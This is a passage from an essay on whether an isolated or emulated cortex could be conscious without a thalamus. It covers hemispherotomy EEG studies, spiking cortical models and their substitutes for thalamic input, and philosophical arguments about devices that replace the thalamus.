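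Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so even a clear positive result leaves the question open. They propose the magnetic-pulse test as a next step. The networks persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they are compatible with the slow waves the Milan team recorded. Stroke patients can show the same combination of a slow EEG and weakened opposition between networks. The EEG is the better guide to the state of the isolated cortex, because functional MRI measures blood flow and the two hemispheres still share a circulation. In the younger of Blauwblomme's patients, an apparent link between the isolated cortex and the cerebellum disappeared when the team removed the signal from a large vein.

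### What caused the slow waves

Hemispherotomy removes the thalamus's input to the cortex, but also the brainstem's arousing transmitters and all signals from the other hemisphere. Any of these losses, or disease, could produce slow waves.

Loss of input from the other hemisphere is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the connected hemisphere lost that input too and did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the change to the loss of input from below the cortex. Disease probably contributed, because the damaged cortex was already slightly slow before surgery, with an exponent between those of wakefulness and the lightest sleep. But disease cannot easily explain why the exponent fell further in every child after surgery, when the seizures had stopped.

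That leaves the thalamus and the arousing transmitters, and the operation removes both at once. The transmitters probably matter more for this change, because in rats a waking pattern survived the loss of most of the thalamus but not the blocking of noradrenaline. The loss of the thalamus better explains the missing spindles and the unusual shape of the waves. If this is correct, the recordings provide little evidence about whether a cortex that receives its usual transmitters also needs a thalamus.

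An animal experiment could separate the two. Researchers could disconnect a hemisphere, supply it with noradrenaline and acetylcholine, and test whether its activity returned to a waking pattern and whether it responded to a pulse in a complex way.

### Setting the excitability of emulated cells

Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility that direct electrical or chemical stimulation could replace the missing input and perhaps restore some form of consciousness. In a patient, this would be difficult and dangerous. Surgeons cannot adjust billions of neurons one by one, a drug in the bloodstream would reach both hemispheres, and making diseased cortex more excitable could restart the seizures.

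Someone running an emulation could do it by changing a few numbers. Arousing transmitters work partly by closing channels through which potassium leaks out of a neuron. A neuron's resting voltage is roughly an average of the voltages towards which its open channels pull it, weighted by how much current each kind lets through. Suppose that potassium channels pull towards −90 millivolts with weight g, and that all the others together pull towards 0 with weight 1:

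V = (−90 × g) / (g + 1)

With these simplified numbers, a neuron with g = 5 rests at −75 millivolts. If the builder lowers g to 2, the neuron rests at −60, much closer to a typical firing threshold of about −55. Making a change like this in every model neuron might keep the emulated cortex out of slow waves. The builder would need to choose the value carefully, since too much excitability could produce something like a seizure.

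Whether an emulated hemisphere would be conscious depends on what the thalamus does besides keeping the cortex excitable. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem and the midline nuclei of the thalamus might be enabling conditions for consciousness, while higher-order nuclei, which link distant cortical areas, might be constituents of it. If they are, a hemisphere emulated without them and given the right excitability would have a waking EEG but no experience, and adjusting g would not correct that.

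## Computer models of cortex and what they use in place of a thalamus

In a living animal, a cortical neuron receives thousands of connections from outside its own patch of cortex. A model neuron without them usually falls silent, so modellers who simulate only part of a brain add a substitute for the missing input. This substitute often serves as a crude stand-in for the thalamus.

Nobody has shown that any of these models is conscious. Their builders test them against recordings of brain activity, and a good match shows only that the model's activity is similar to the brain's.

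### Random spikes in place of the rest of the brain

Potjans and Diesmann (2012), in *The Cell-Type Specific Cortical Microcircuit*, modelled the neurons under one square millimetre of early sensory cortex, with 77,169 cells and about 300 million synapses. Their model has become a standard one. It has one excitatory and one inhibitory group of neurons in each of layers 4, 5 and 6, and another pair for layers 2 and 3 combined. Cells connect at random, with the probability of a connection between any two groups taken from anatomical and physiological studies.

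Each cell is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a cell that fires impulses. Its voltage V follows

τ × dV/dt = (E − V) + R × I

where E is the resting voltage, I is the input current, R is the cell's resistance and τ determines how quickly it responds. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and its voltage resets. The cell has no separate dendrites, so there is no apical coupling for a thalamic signal to control.

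The model has an optional thalamic input. *Model description*, a specification that Diesmann's institute, INM-6, updated in March 2026, describes this input as 902 cells that connect only to layers 4 and 6. The cells fire at random for 10 milliseconds at an average rate of 120 impulses per second, or about one impulse each, and are otherwise silent. The cortical cells cannot influence them, so the model has no loop between cortex and thalamus.

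The rest of the outside input is a steady background. Each cortical cell receives between 1,500 and 2,900 external connections, each firing 8 times per second on average. Without this background, the cells would settle at their resting voltage and stop firing. A cell rests at −65 millivolts and fires at −50, so a steady current has to raise its voltage by 15 millivolts. With a resistance of 40 megohms, that takes 15 / 40 = 0.375 nanoamperes. An excitatory cell in layer 5 receives about 0.7 nanoamperes from its 2,000 background connections, nearly twice as much as it needs. Inhibition within the network stops the cells from firing too fast.

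Modellers disagree about what the background represents. INM-6 labels it as input from other cortical areas, while *neuroAIx-Framework*, a paper on faster hardware for such models, describes it as cortical or thalamic. The label does not affect the simulation, which represents each connection only as a rate and a strength. A builder who added this background and called it cortical might therefore be supplying the excitation that a living cortex gets from its thalamus.

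The background input does not have to be random. INM-6 replaced the random impulses with a constant current of the same average size and reports similar activity statistics.

The model's firing rates resemble those in the cortex of awake animals at rest. Open Source Brain's *Spiking cortical network model* points out that the inhibitory cells fire faster than the excitatory ones although both have identical properties, so the difference must come from the wiring. This is a good result, but realistic firing rates are weak evidence that a stand-in does everything a thalamus does, because the cortex of Fuller's rats also seemed to work normally after the rats lost most of the thalamus.

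A more detailed model of the rat's touch cortex uses much the same approach. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) adjusted ten numbers to obtain realistic activity. Nine set the strength of outside input to different groups of cells, and one set how noisy that input was. The fitted strengths agreed with estimates of how many synapses each group was missing because the model left out the rest of the brain. A builder might therefore be able to estimate from anatomy how much replacement excitation each layer needs, instead of finding it by trial and error.

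### Larger models

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), where some of the team work. Each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, according to GeekWire (2025), and Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated activity as a resting state.

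Even this many compartments may not be enough for apical coupling. The project's page, Neulite's *Publication*, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models. Modellers normally use this term for a cell that has voltage-sensitive channels only around the cell body, with dendrites that act as passive cables. Such a cell can have a very realistic shape but cannot produce a calcium spike in its apical dendrite. If the Fugaku neurons are of this type, they have no apical coupling for a thalamic signal to gate.

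Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, told GeekWire that it lacked plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input. The model would need neuromodulators, such as noradrenaline, and better sensory input before it could properly test a stand-in for the thalamus. The team showed that a simulation of this size was technically possible, but Arkhipov stressed that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

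Other large models reproduce activity that a cortex can also produce when cut off from the thalamus. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* represents each area of one hemisphere by a column of one square millimetre, with 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses in total. When the connections between areas are strong enough, the model reproduces some of the correlations in functional MRI scans of people at rest. Bauer and colleagues found such correlations in isolated hemispheres too, so reproducing them is a poor test of whether a model's substitute for the thalamus works.

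*Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* describes a spiking model of the mouse brain in which slow oscillations of 0.5 to 4 cycles per second emerge from the wiring. A model cortex can evidently develop a rhythm like that of deep sleep without anyone intending it to.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model, a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses run on a supercomputer in Shenzhen in September 2026. The model includes the cerebellum, the brainstem and other regions below the cortex, so it seems to need no stand-in for the thalamus.

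But its thalamus is probably very rough. The team divided the brain into small blocks, set the number of neurons in each from MRI scans, and filled the blocks with circuits of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A cortical block has fewer than 900,000 neurons on average, while a block below the cortex has about 46 million. At that resolution, the small intralaminar nuclei would probably merge with their neighbours. The cells also lack the calcium channels that let thalamic neurons fire in bursts, and they still need random background input.

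CerebroSim is not an emulation of anyone's brain either, because the scans give only the strength of connections between blocks. The program generates individual synapses from random numbers within those limits, and regenerates them when needed because storing them all would take too much memory. Feng and colleagues illustrate the results with the activity of 5,638 neurons from the touch cortex, a very small sample of the model, and describe how it differs between a normal and an epileptic condition. This comparison does not test whether the simulated thalamus works like a real one.

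### Models with an explicit thalamus

Izhikevich and Edelman's model, described in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008), is much smaller, with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, but it includes several thalamic nuclei that exchange signals with a six-layered cortex. It combines long-distance connections from scans of human brains with local circuits from the cat's visual cortex. According to the review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, the model has 22 types of neuron and produces several rhythms like those in the human EEG, although nobody programmed them in.

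Izhikevich and Edelman also ran the model without random input, and it kept itself active. Potjans and Diesmann's patch of cortex, by contrast, needs constant input from outside. Long-distance connections between cortical areas may have been enough to sustain the activity, so the result does not show that the simulated thalamus was responsible. Removing the thalamus from the same model would test this directly.

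In another run they changed a single impulse, and within half a second the network's firing pattern was completely different. The review counts this sensitivity to starting conditions as a shortcoming. Even an almost perfect replacement for the thalamus would soon alter an impulse somewhere, and the emulation would then no longer match the original impulse by impulse. A fair test of the replacement would therefore compare the emulation and the original by the statistics of their activity and their responses to the same events.

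*Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005) describes a model of two visual areas and the parts of the thalamus and reticular nucleus connected to them. The model has thousands of neurons and millions of connections. Changing the cells' properties to imitate the effect of neurotransmitters that promote arousal switches the model between irregular waking activity and the slow waves of sleep. This shows how a global change in excitability can switch the state, but because the thalamus is present in both states, it doesn't show whether the switch would work without one.

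A loop through the thalamus can also be very simple. In *Global segregation of cortical activity and metastable dynamics*, the intralaminar nuclei receive a steady current that represents arousal from the brainstem, and they excite cells across the cortex. The cortex excites the reticular nucleus, which inhibits the intralaminar nuclei, so as the cortex becomes more active, it receives less excitation from them.

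The loop in dendritic integration theory does the opposite, because activity in layer-5 cells helps keep them coupled. A builder who wanted to include a loop would have to choose between these designs or combine them, since the first steadies overall activity and the second sustains particular signals.

### A thalamus reduced to two numbers

Some models focus on the layer-5 neurons that matter in dendritic integration theory. Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*, simulated a sheet of several thousand of these neurons. Each has one compartment for the cell body and nearby dendrites, and another for the apical dendrite. Cells excite their neighbours and inhibit cells further away. If a cell's apical compartment receives enough input within 25 milliseconds, its cell body switches from firing single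 impulses to firing bursts.

The model has no thalamic cells. Both compartments receive random input, and two parameters represent the effects of the thalamus and the arousing transmitters on the cells. The first, β, sets how strongly the apical dendrite is coupled to the cell body. At 0 the cells cannot burst, and at 1 they fire only in bursts. The second, σ, sets how far neighbouring cells share apical input. A low value imitates targeted input, such as that from core cells, and a high value imitates the diffuse input expected of matrix cells.

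Munn and colleagues ran the model for 20 simulated seconds at each combination of the two numbers. The average firing rate rose from 2 impulses per second without bursts to 30 with the maximum number. They then divided the sheet into 100 patches and measured how complex the patches' activity was and how closely groups of patches were connected. They also estimated integrated information, which is roughly the information in the whole network's activity that its parts do not contain separately.

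Integrated information peaked when the cells were about half coupled and neighbours shared much of their apical input. Stronger coupling produced so many bursts that the measure fell again. A stand-in for the thalamus that always coupled every cell as strongly as possible would therefore keep integrated information below its peak, at least in this model. Stronger coupling also made power fall less steeply with frequency, whereas Colombo and colleagues found a steep fall over isolated human cortex.

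The team compared the model's measures with recordings from the surface of the cortex in two macaques during sleep and waking, and with scalp EEGs from people who were awake, dreaming or anaesthetised. Different combinations of β and σ best matched unconsciousness, dreaming and waking. In the range of values that matched waking, bursts spread in broad cascades between connected cells.

The agreement comes from adjusting two numbers until a few summary measures fit, so another mechanism might have fitted equally well. The simulated patches are also far smaller than the areas that scalp electrodes record from, as Munn and colleagues acknowledge.

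A more specific problem is that a cell in the model can burst only with help from its apical compartment, whereas Tang found that most bursts in the visual cortex of awake mice did not need the apical dendrite. If that is true across the cortex, real brains could have the cascades without the coupling that causes them in the model. A high value of integrated information would not prove experience either. It would show that the network's parts interact in a certain way, and researchers disagree about whether consciousness consists in such interaction.

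In another model by members of the same group, published in *PNAS* in 2023, simulated thalamic input controls the coupling. Integrated information was again highest at an intermediate point, where the cells burst together but the pattern of bursts kept changing.

Christopher Whyte and other members of the group later built a model with matrix cells that receive signals from layer-5 neurons and send signals back. It reproduced several results from Takahashi's whisker experiments, including the effects of disturbing different parts of the circuit. The modellers then used the same settings to simulate visual rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between the two. The dominant image was the one whose layer-5 and matrix cells were exciting each other into bursts.

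The modellers used the whisker results to guide the model's design, so it was expected to reproduce them. The rivalry result is better evidence, because they had not adjusted the settings to produce it. In both tasks, though, the model's "perception" is only the activity of one group of simulated cells.

### Four kinds of stand-in

These models suggest four ways to replace the thalamus in a cortex-only emulation:

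- constant or random drive, which excites all the cells
- a global switch, which couples or uncouples every apical dendrite at once
- regional gates, which control the coupling separately in each part of the cortex
- a closed loop, which sets those gates according to what the cortex has just done

The earlier rule for a single layer-5 neuron shows how they differ. Input of at least 10 near the cell body produces one impulse. If the gate is open, a calcium spike adds two more impulses when the apical total reaches 12. That total is the apical input, plus 6 if the cell has just fired.

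Suppose one such cell represents each of three cortical columns. A stimulus adds 8 units near the cell body. Columns 1 and 2 always receive 8 units of feedback on their apical dendrites. Column 3 never receives a stimulus but always receives strong feedback of 15 units, as if the brain firmly expected something that was not there. The stimulus appears at column 1, then at columns 1 and 2, and then at column 2 alone for two steps.

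Every stand-in in the table adds 4 units near each cell body. The global switch is on, and the regional gates follow a fixed programme that opens only column 1. The closed loop starts with every gate shut and then, at each step, opens the gate of the column that fired most in the previous step. Each entry gives the impulses from columns 1, 2 and 3.

| Stand-in | Step 1: stimulus at column 1 | Step 2: columns 1 and 2 | Step 3: column 2 | Step 4: column 2 |
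|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Constant drive | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Global switch | 3, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
| Regional gates | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Closed loop | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

**Constant drive** makes the cells respond to a stimulus again, because 8 + 4 = 12, which is above the threshold. It could reproduce the realistic firing rates of Potjans and Diesmann's model and perhaps the waking pattern that Constantinople and Bruno recorded without thalamic input. A randomly varying drive could also imitate changes in readiness. But drive alone cannot reproduce the difference in apical coupling between awake and anaesthetised mice. Raising the drive from 4 to 10 would only make every column fire all the time, even without a stimulus.

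A global switch could reproduce that difference, because turning it off reduces each column's output to what it would be with constant drive. The β in Munn and colleagues' 2023 model is such a switch, and a builder who never wanted the emulation to sleep could leave β fixed. Column 3 now fires without a stimulus, as in a false alarm in Takahashi's mice or an image in a dream.

A global switch cannot uncouple one area while the rest stays coupled, as Suzuki and Larkum did by silencing a single thalamic nucleus. It also has the same effect on all the competing stimuli in step 2, so the cortex's own inhibitory cells would have to select between them.

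**Regional gates** can reproduce that local loss of coupling and favour one stimulus over another. None of the models described above uses exactly this arrangement, but a modeller could create it by giving each region its own value of β. It is hard to know when to open each gate. In steps 3 and 4, the stimulus is at column 2, but the programme still keeps the gate open at column 1, so neither column produces extra impulses.

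Izhikevich and Edelman's experiment suggests that playing back gate settings recorded from a living brain would soon fail in an emulation. Once the emulated cortex had diverged from the original, the recorded settings would no longer match its activity.

**A closed loop** avoids this by setting the gates according to cortical activity. At step 1, column 1 fires one impulse, which opens its gate for step 2. Column 1 then fires three impulses, while column 2, with an equally strong stimulus, fires only one. When the stimulus at column 1 disappears, the loop opens the gate at column 2 after a one-step delay.

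Of the four, only the closed loop could reproduce the pulvinar's response to the vanishing disc, or a thalamic signal that comes after the cortex's response to an image, as may have happened in Fang's patients. It also produces a crude form of backward masking, because a stimulus that lasts a single step is gone by the time its gate opens.

This loop also fails because column 3 never fires while its gate is shut, so the gate never opens. An emulation with this stand-in could not imagine or dream from feedback alone. A better rule might open some gates at random or in response to strong feedback. No version of the loop would explain why Fuller's rats stayed awake without most of the thalamus, since they had lost most of the tissue that completes the loop. Direct excitation or a global change in the cells' properties is a better explanation.

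The loop in the table is a one-line program and contains no thalamic cells. Whether closing the loop this way would be enough for experience depends on one's theory of consciousness.

### Equivalent dynamics from different anatomy

In their 2026 review, Munn and colleagues say that a key lesson of computer modelling is that different anatomical arrangements can produce equivalent dynamics. If so, a substitute might perform the thalamus's functions without resembling it anatomically.

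Different mechanisms can produce the same result in these models. In the model by Lemieux's team, either of two quite different changes could restore slow waves. In Whyte's model of visual rivalry, a loop through the thalamus produces the alternation between percepts, but older models produce it with two groups of cortical cells that inhibit each other and gradually become less responsive. A person who reported this alternation could have either mechanism.

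INM-6's specification contains an exact example of how a neuron can receive the same average input and the same fluctuations from a quarter of its connections. Suppose a neuron receives K connections of strength w, each firing at random at rate r. The average input is proportional to K × w × r, and its variance, which measures how much it fluctuates, is proportional to K × w² × r. Now remove three-quarters of the connections and double the strength of the rest. The variance is unchanged, because ¼ × 2² = 1. The average falls by half, because ¼ × 2 = ½, but a constant current can restore it.

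However, Sacha van Albada and two colleagues, including Diesmann, showed in 2015 that reducing the number of connections in a network generally changes how the activity of different neurons is correlated, even when their average activity stays the same. If consciousness depends on the exchange of signals across the cortex, those correlations could matter more than the averages.

Two systems are therefore equivalent only in what someone has measured. In the table above, regional gates and the closed loop give identical results at steps 2 and 3. A researcher who recorded only those steps would think the two were interchangeable, although they respond differently when a stimulus first appears or when it stays in a new place. Two models might likewise look the same at rest but react differently to a magnetic pulse or a drug.

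Munn and colleagues warn that abstract models can leave out so much that they describe a system that is "not brain-like at all". They think variation between cells is useful because it gives the brain a range of activity patterns to choose from. They predict that action selection would gradually worsen if all layer-5 neurons had the same threshold for bursting and all thalamic cells had the same type of projection, and that this impairment would depend on the loss of variation rather than on a change in the average. A uniform stand-in for the thalamus could therefore cause this problem even if its average strength were right.

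They also predict that rodents, monkeys and humans will show similar dynamics when they select an action, even though their thalamic cells differ. If this is right, an emulation probably does not need to copy every thalamic cell type. But all these animals have a thalamus, so similarities between them cannot show that a cortex could do without one.

A more useful test would start from a model with a full thalamus, such as Izhikevich and Edelman's. Researchers could replace its thalamus with one kind of stand-in at a time, without readjusting the cortex, and compare the responses to pulses, competing stimuli and the silencing of individual regions. Any stand-in that failed would show which thalamic function the model cortex depended on.

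## Replacing the thalamus with a device: what the theories predict

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's thalamus with an electronic device. The device receives every signal that her senses, brainstem and cortex used to send to the thalamus. It returns the signals the thalamus would have returned, at the same moments and to the same synapses. Nobody can build such a device, but imagining one lets us consider losing the thalamus's living cells while keeping the signals they send, whereas a stroke destroys both.

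This device is called the replica. The surgeons later swap it for two of the simpler stand-ins. One, the closed loop, is a small program that opens the gate wherever the cortex has just fired most. The other, the global switch, is a steady signal that keeps every gate open. Finally, engineers copy her cortex and run the copy on a digital computer, together with a model of one of the devices.

The replica would have to do more than excite the cortex. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* distinguishes two kinds of route from one cortical area through the thalamus to another. Feedback routes, from higher areas to lower ones, act mainly through metabotropic glutamate receptors, which help keep apical dendrites coupled. Feedforward routes, from lower areas to higher ones, drive their target cells through strong synapses. The steady signal might do some of what the feedback routes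 do, but it could not pass on what one cortical area had just sent to another.

### Replacing the thalamus one cell at a time

The best-known argument that the replica would preserve her experience is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers argued that a system's experience is fully determined by its functional organisation, which is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs. He imagined silicon chips gradually replacing a brain's neurons, but the argument works the same way for the thalamus alone.

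Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a woman's thalamus with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, and they repeat this until no thalamic neurons remain. If she has no experience at the end, then her experience either vanished when one particular chip went in or faded gradually as more were added.

A sudden loss of experience is hard to believe, because the brain rarely depends so heavily on one neuron. If her experience faded instead, at some stage a bright red apple would look dull pink to her. But the chips leave the rest of her brain working as before, so she would still sincerely call the apple bright red. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that an attentive, rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that it would not fade.

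He has a second argument against the idea that she would stay conscious but have different experiences. The surgeons keep her old thalamus alive beside the device and install a switch between them. If red looked different to her with each, flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change how it looked, yet she would notice nothing.

Schwitzgebel (2010) replies in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could miss a real difference in experience. By design, the switch doesn't affect any process that could lead the subject to report a change. She would therefore report no change whether or not her experience changed, so her report is no evidence either way. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post defends Chalmers by noting that Chalmers calls such errors implausible, not logically impossible. That describes Chalmers's argument fairly, but Schwitzgebel's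 point is that the errors are not even implausible in so unusual a case.

The fading argument has a similar weakness. Someone who doubts the woman's reports when the device is complete has little reason to trust them when half the chips are in place.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) opposes the gradual replacement argument and presents it as an induction. One chip makes a negligible difference to the person's experience, so the next does too, and so on to the last. In that form the argument fails, because many negligible changes can add up to a large one. Chalmers's own version is better because it depends on what the intermediate stages would be like.

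Even if Chalmers is right, it may be impossible to build the replica from chips. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation. The argument also gives no reason to think that the steady signal would preserve the woman's experience, because the signal does not respond to the cortex and so changes the functional organisation. She might behave differently with it, and might say that her experience had changed.

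### Broadcasting across the cortex

How much of that organisation a device must keep depends on what consciousness is. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of frontal and parietal areas takes it up and broadcasts it to specialised areas throughout the cortex. Supporters call this sudden spread of activity ignition. Aru and colleagues noted in 2019 that the theory includes the thalamus but gives it a minor role.

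The replica would preserve the broadcasting, so the woman would be conscious. She would also be conscious with the steady signal, as long as her cortex could still ignite. Researchers could test for ignition by showing her faint images and checking whether activity spread through the workspace when she reported seeing one.

The sensory signal might not spread. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* suggests that feedforward routes through the thalamus help signals from sensory areas set off ignition. If they do, the device's steady signal could leave her with a waking EEG but little or no awareness of what she was looking at. A workspace theorist would then want a better device, but only to restore the broadcast, and stronger connections between cortical areas might do that just as well.

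The same reasoning applies to software. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, write that supporters of the theory should regard any artificial system with an equivalent workspace as conscious, and that some recent AI systems already have something like one. On this theory, a cortex-only emulation that broadcast its contents would be conscious. It would need a stand-in for the thalamus only if it could not broadcast without one.

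Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, requires even less of the device. It ties consciousness to feedback between cortical areas, with no need for a broadcast through the frontal cortex, so any device that kept this feedback going would be enough.

### Two readings of dendritic integration theory

Dendritic integration theory gives conflicting answers about the steady signal, because its authors have described the role of the thalamus in two ways.

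On one reading, consciousness depends on apical coupling, whatever causes the coupling. Suzuki and Aru come close to this by locating the switch in the dendrites. *Dendritic Integration Theory*, the abstract of a talk by Larkum, similarly describes the hallmark of conscious processing as the flexible integration of different streams of data within cells. If this is right, the replica, the small program and the steady signal could all keep the woman conscious. So could a drug that activated the right receptors in a cortex with no device attached.

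Related work suggests that structures other than the thalamus could supply the input to apical dendrites. *Apical amplification* emphasises that these dendrites receive input from many structures below the cortex, including the arousal systems. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, which models a brain wave that accompanies hearing a faint sound, also allows for input from several sources to trigger calcium spikes. But input alone was not enough in Suzuki and Larkum's anaesthetised mice, so a substitute for the thalamus would also have to keep the dendrites coupled to the cell bodies.

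On the other reading, the loop through the thalamus is itself part of consciousness. In Aru and colleagues' 2019 paper, the loops within the cortex and those through the thalamus together form a "thalamo-cortical broadcasting system". Non-specific thalamic cells project so widely that bursts from a few columns of cortex could reach the whole system through them. The paper's prediction that the cortex alone is unconscious fits this reading.

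On this reading, the steady signal would fail because the woman's layer-5 neurons would be coupled, but their messages to the device would go no further. The drug would fail for the same reason. The replica should succeed, since the argument concerns what the thalamus does in the circuit and the replica does the same. The small program is harder to judge because the theory does not specify how much of the cortex's message the device must relay.

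Suzuki and Aru (2025) do not fully settle on the first reading. They still expect uncoupling to shut down the loops, so coupling might matter only because it lets the loops run. In that case, the steady signal would maintain the coupling to no effect, because the loops would be missing.

This difference could be tested if the steady signal existed. If the woman woke up with it and described the room in detail, including things she had not expected to see, that would be good evidence for the coupling reading. A supporter of the loop reading could reply that unconscious processing had produced the description, but this reply would undermine the evidence for dendritic integration theory, which also consists of reports and trained responses.

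Gidon, Aru and Larkum have raised a third possibility, that the coupling and the loop matter only because they change when the cell body fires. If so, an emulation with very simple neurons could be enough, provided they fired at the right times. They say the theory is "agnostic" about this, a conclusion they reached by considering a stranger kind of replacement.

### Playing back the brain's activity

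In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagined recording every impulse in a person's brain while she looks at a green light and presses a button to say that she sees it. Later, electrodes hold each neuron's voltage at its recorded value, so it fires exactly as it did before and other neurons cannot affect it. The neurons that control her hand fire too, so she presses the button again. They asked whether she also sees green again.

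Anyone who thinks she still sees green during the replay has to consider two further steps. First, the experimenters use light to block all the synapses in her brain. Her neurons can no longer influence one another, but every cell fires as before because the replay was already overriding that influence. Second, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay in both it and the rest of the brain. If she still sees green, it is hard to say why further cuts should matter, and the argument leads to a conscious brain whose neurons are scattered across the world.

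Gidon and colleagues contrast this replay, in which living neurons remain but no longer affect one another, with older thought experiments in which microchips replace the neurons and still affect one another as the neurons did.

They then ask at which point each theory implies the experience ends. Besides the theories already described, they consider higher-order theory, which ties consciousness to the brain's processing of its own mental states, and theories that associate it with the brain's electromagnetic field. They also consider the philosopher John Searle's biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on the causal powers of living brains.

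| Theory | Point at which the person would stop seeing green |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | None that follows from the theory, even with scattered neurons |
| Global workspace and higher-order | None that clearly follows, though supporters might doubt the disconnected brain |
| Dendritic integration | No answer |
| Electromagnetic field | When surgeons move the visual cortex, because this alters the field |
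| Integrated information | As soon as the replay begins |
| Searle's biological naturalism | Depends on which biological process has the right causal powers |

Dendritic integration theory makes no prediction here because the electrodes act on the cell body. They reproduce the apical dendrite's effect on the cell's firing but bypass the dendrite.

Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with the heart. If electrodes replayed the recorded activity of every heart muscle cell, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer influenced each other. They ask why the brain should be different. One possible reason is that some processes consist of one thing responding to another. If two loudspeakers each play one side of a recorded conversation, we hear the same words, but neither loudspeaker is responding to the other. The theories differ on whether experience is more like pumping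 or conversing, so we can't use the comparison to choose between them.

The replay suggests another device for the woman with no thalamus, one that plays back recorded pulses and ignores her cortex. Suppose the replica sends a pulse to a patch of cortex one step after the patch fires. While she looks at a green light, the patch fires at steps 1, 3 and 4, and the replica sends pulses at steps 2, 4 and 5. The playback device could send the same three pulses from a recording. As long as everything happens as it did when the recording was made, her cortex receives the same signals from either device. If a fly crosses her view and the patch also fires at step 2, the replica will add a pulse at step 3 and the playback device will not.

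*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends the idea that a simulation could be conscious, implies that this difference matters even when there is no fly. On this account, a system carries out a computation only if it goes through the right sequence of states and its physical parts would make it respond correctly if someone intervened.

An engineer might try to meet this requirement by attaching the replica to the playback device as a backup that takes over only when the cortex departs from the recording. The combination would then respond correctly to a fly. But the paper also requires the parts responsible for such responses to contribute to what the system actually does, and the backup would do nothing until a fly appeared. The paper's requirements therefore exclude recordings but allow software that calculates each signal from the state of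 the cortex.

Playing back thalamic signals is much less drastic than the replay that Gidon and colleagues describe, because the woman's cortical neurons would still respond to each other and the device would supply only some of their input. Someone could therefore deny that a brain under full replay is conscious and still accept the playback device. Gidon and colleagues also point out that if consciousness requires cause and effect between neurons, visual implants can control only so much of the visual cortex before adding more electrodes makes conscious vision worse.

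### Physical connections and software

Integrated information theory clearly implies that the replay would not be conscious. The theory bases consciousness on everything that a system's parts could do to each other, including what they never do. It defines a conscious system as the set of physical elements with the greatest irreducible power to affect itself. Forcing every neuron to follow a recording removes that power, even if the neurons fire as before.

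For the woman with the device, the theory's prediction depends on whether her thalamus was part of this set. Aru, Larkum and Shine report that the theory places conscious integration mainly in the posterior cortex. If the thalamus lies outside the set, replacing it should matter only through the effects on the cortex, and a crude device might be enough.

If the thalamus is inside the set, how the device is built matters as well as what signals it sends. A replica with one physical part for each thalamic cell, connected as the cells were, might preserve the structure, but a single fast processor that calculated all the signals in turn probably would not, even if the cortex received the same signals from both.

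The theory's prediction changes if everything runs as software. According to Aru, Larkum and Shine, the theory implies that no software-based system is conscious, because software lacks real causal power. A line of code may describe one neuron exciting another, but no two parts of the computer are connected in that way. The woman could therefore be fully conscious with the device in her head, while a perfect digital copy of her cortex and the device would not be. Adding an excellent emulated thalamus would not make the copy conscious, but running the copy on special hardware with the right physical connections might.

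The standard objection is that nobody could test such a verdict. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) gives a general version, which it calls the substitution argument. Researchers learn about experience mostly from what people say and do. Suppose they replace one system with another that says and does the same things. If a theory's verdict changes, the theory conflicts with the reports. If its verdict can never change while the reports stay the same, the theory is trivial, because it adds nothing to them.

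The argument began as a criticism of integrated information theory, but the 2025 paper extends it to functionalist theories. It uses higher-order theory as its example and replaces the original program with the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Workspace theory seems open to the same problem, since the shortest program might not contain a workspace.

In the woman's case, surgeons could alternate between the single processor and the replica with many parts, and she would describe the same room. No one could tell from her words which device preserved her experience. A theory may still be a useful guide to such cases, because scientists often rely on a tested theory in cases where they cannot test it. But the objection is a reason not to be very confident in a verdict that contradicts everything the person says.

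### Detail inside cells

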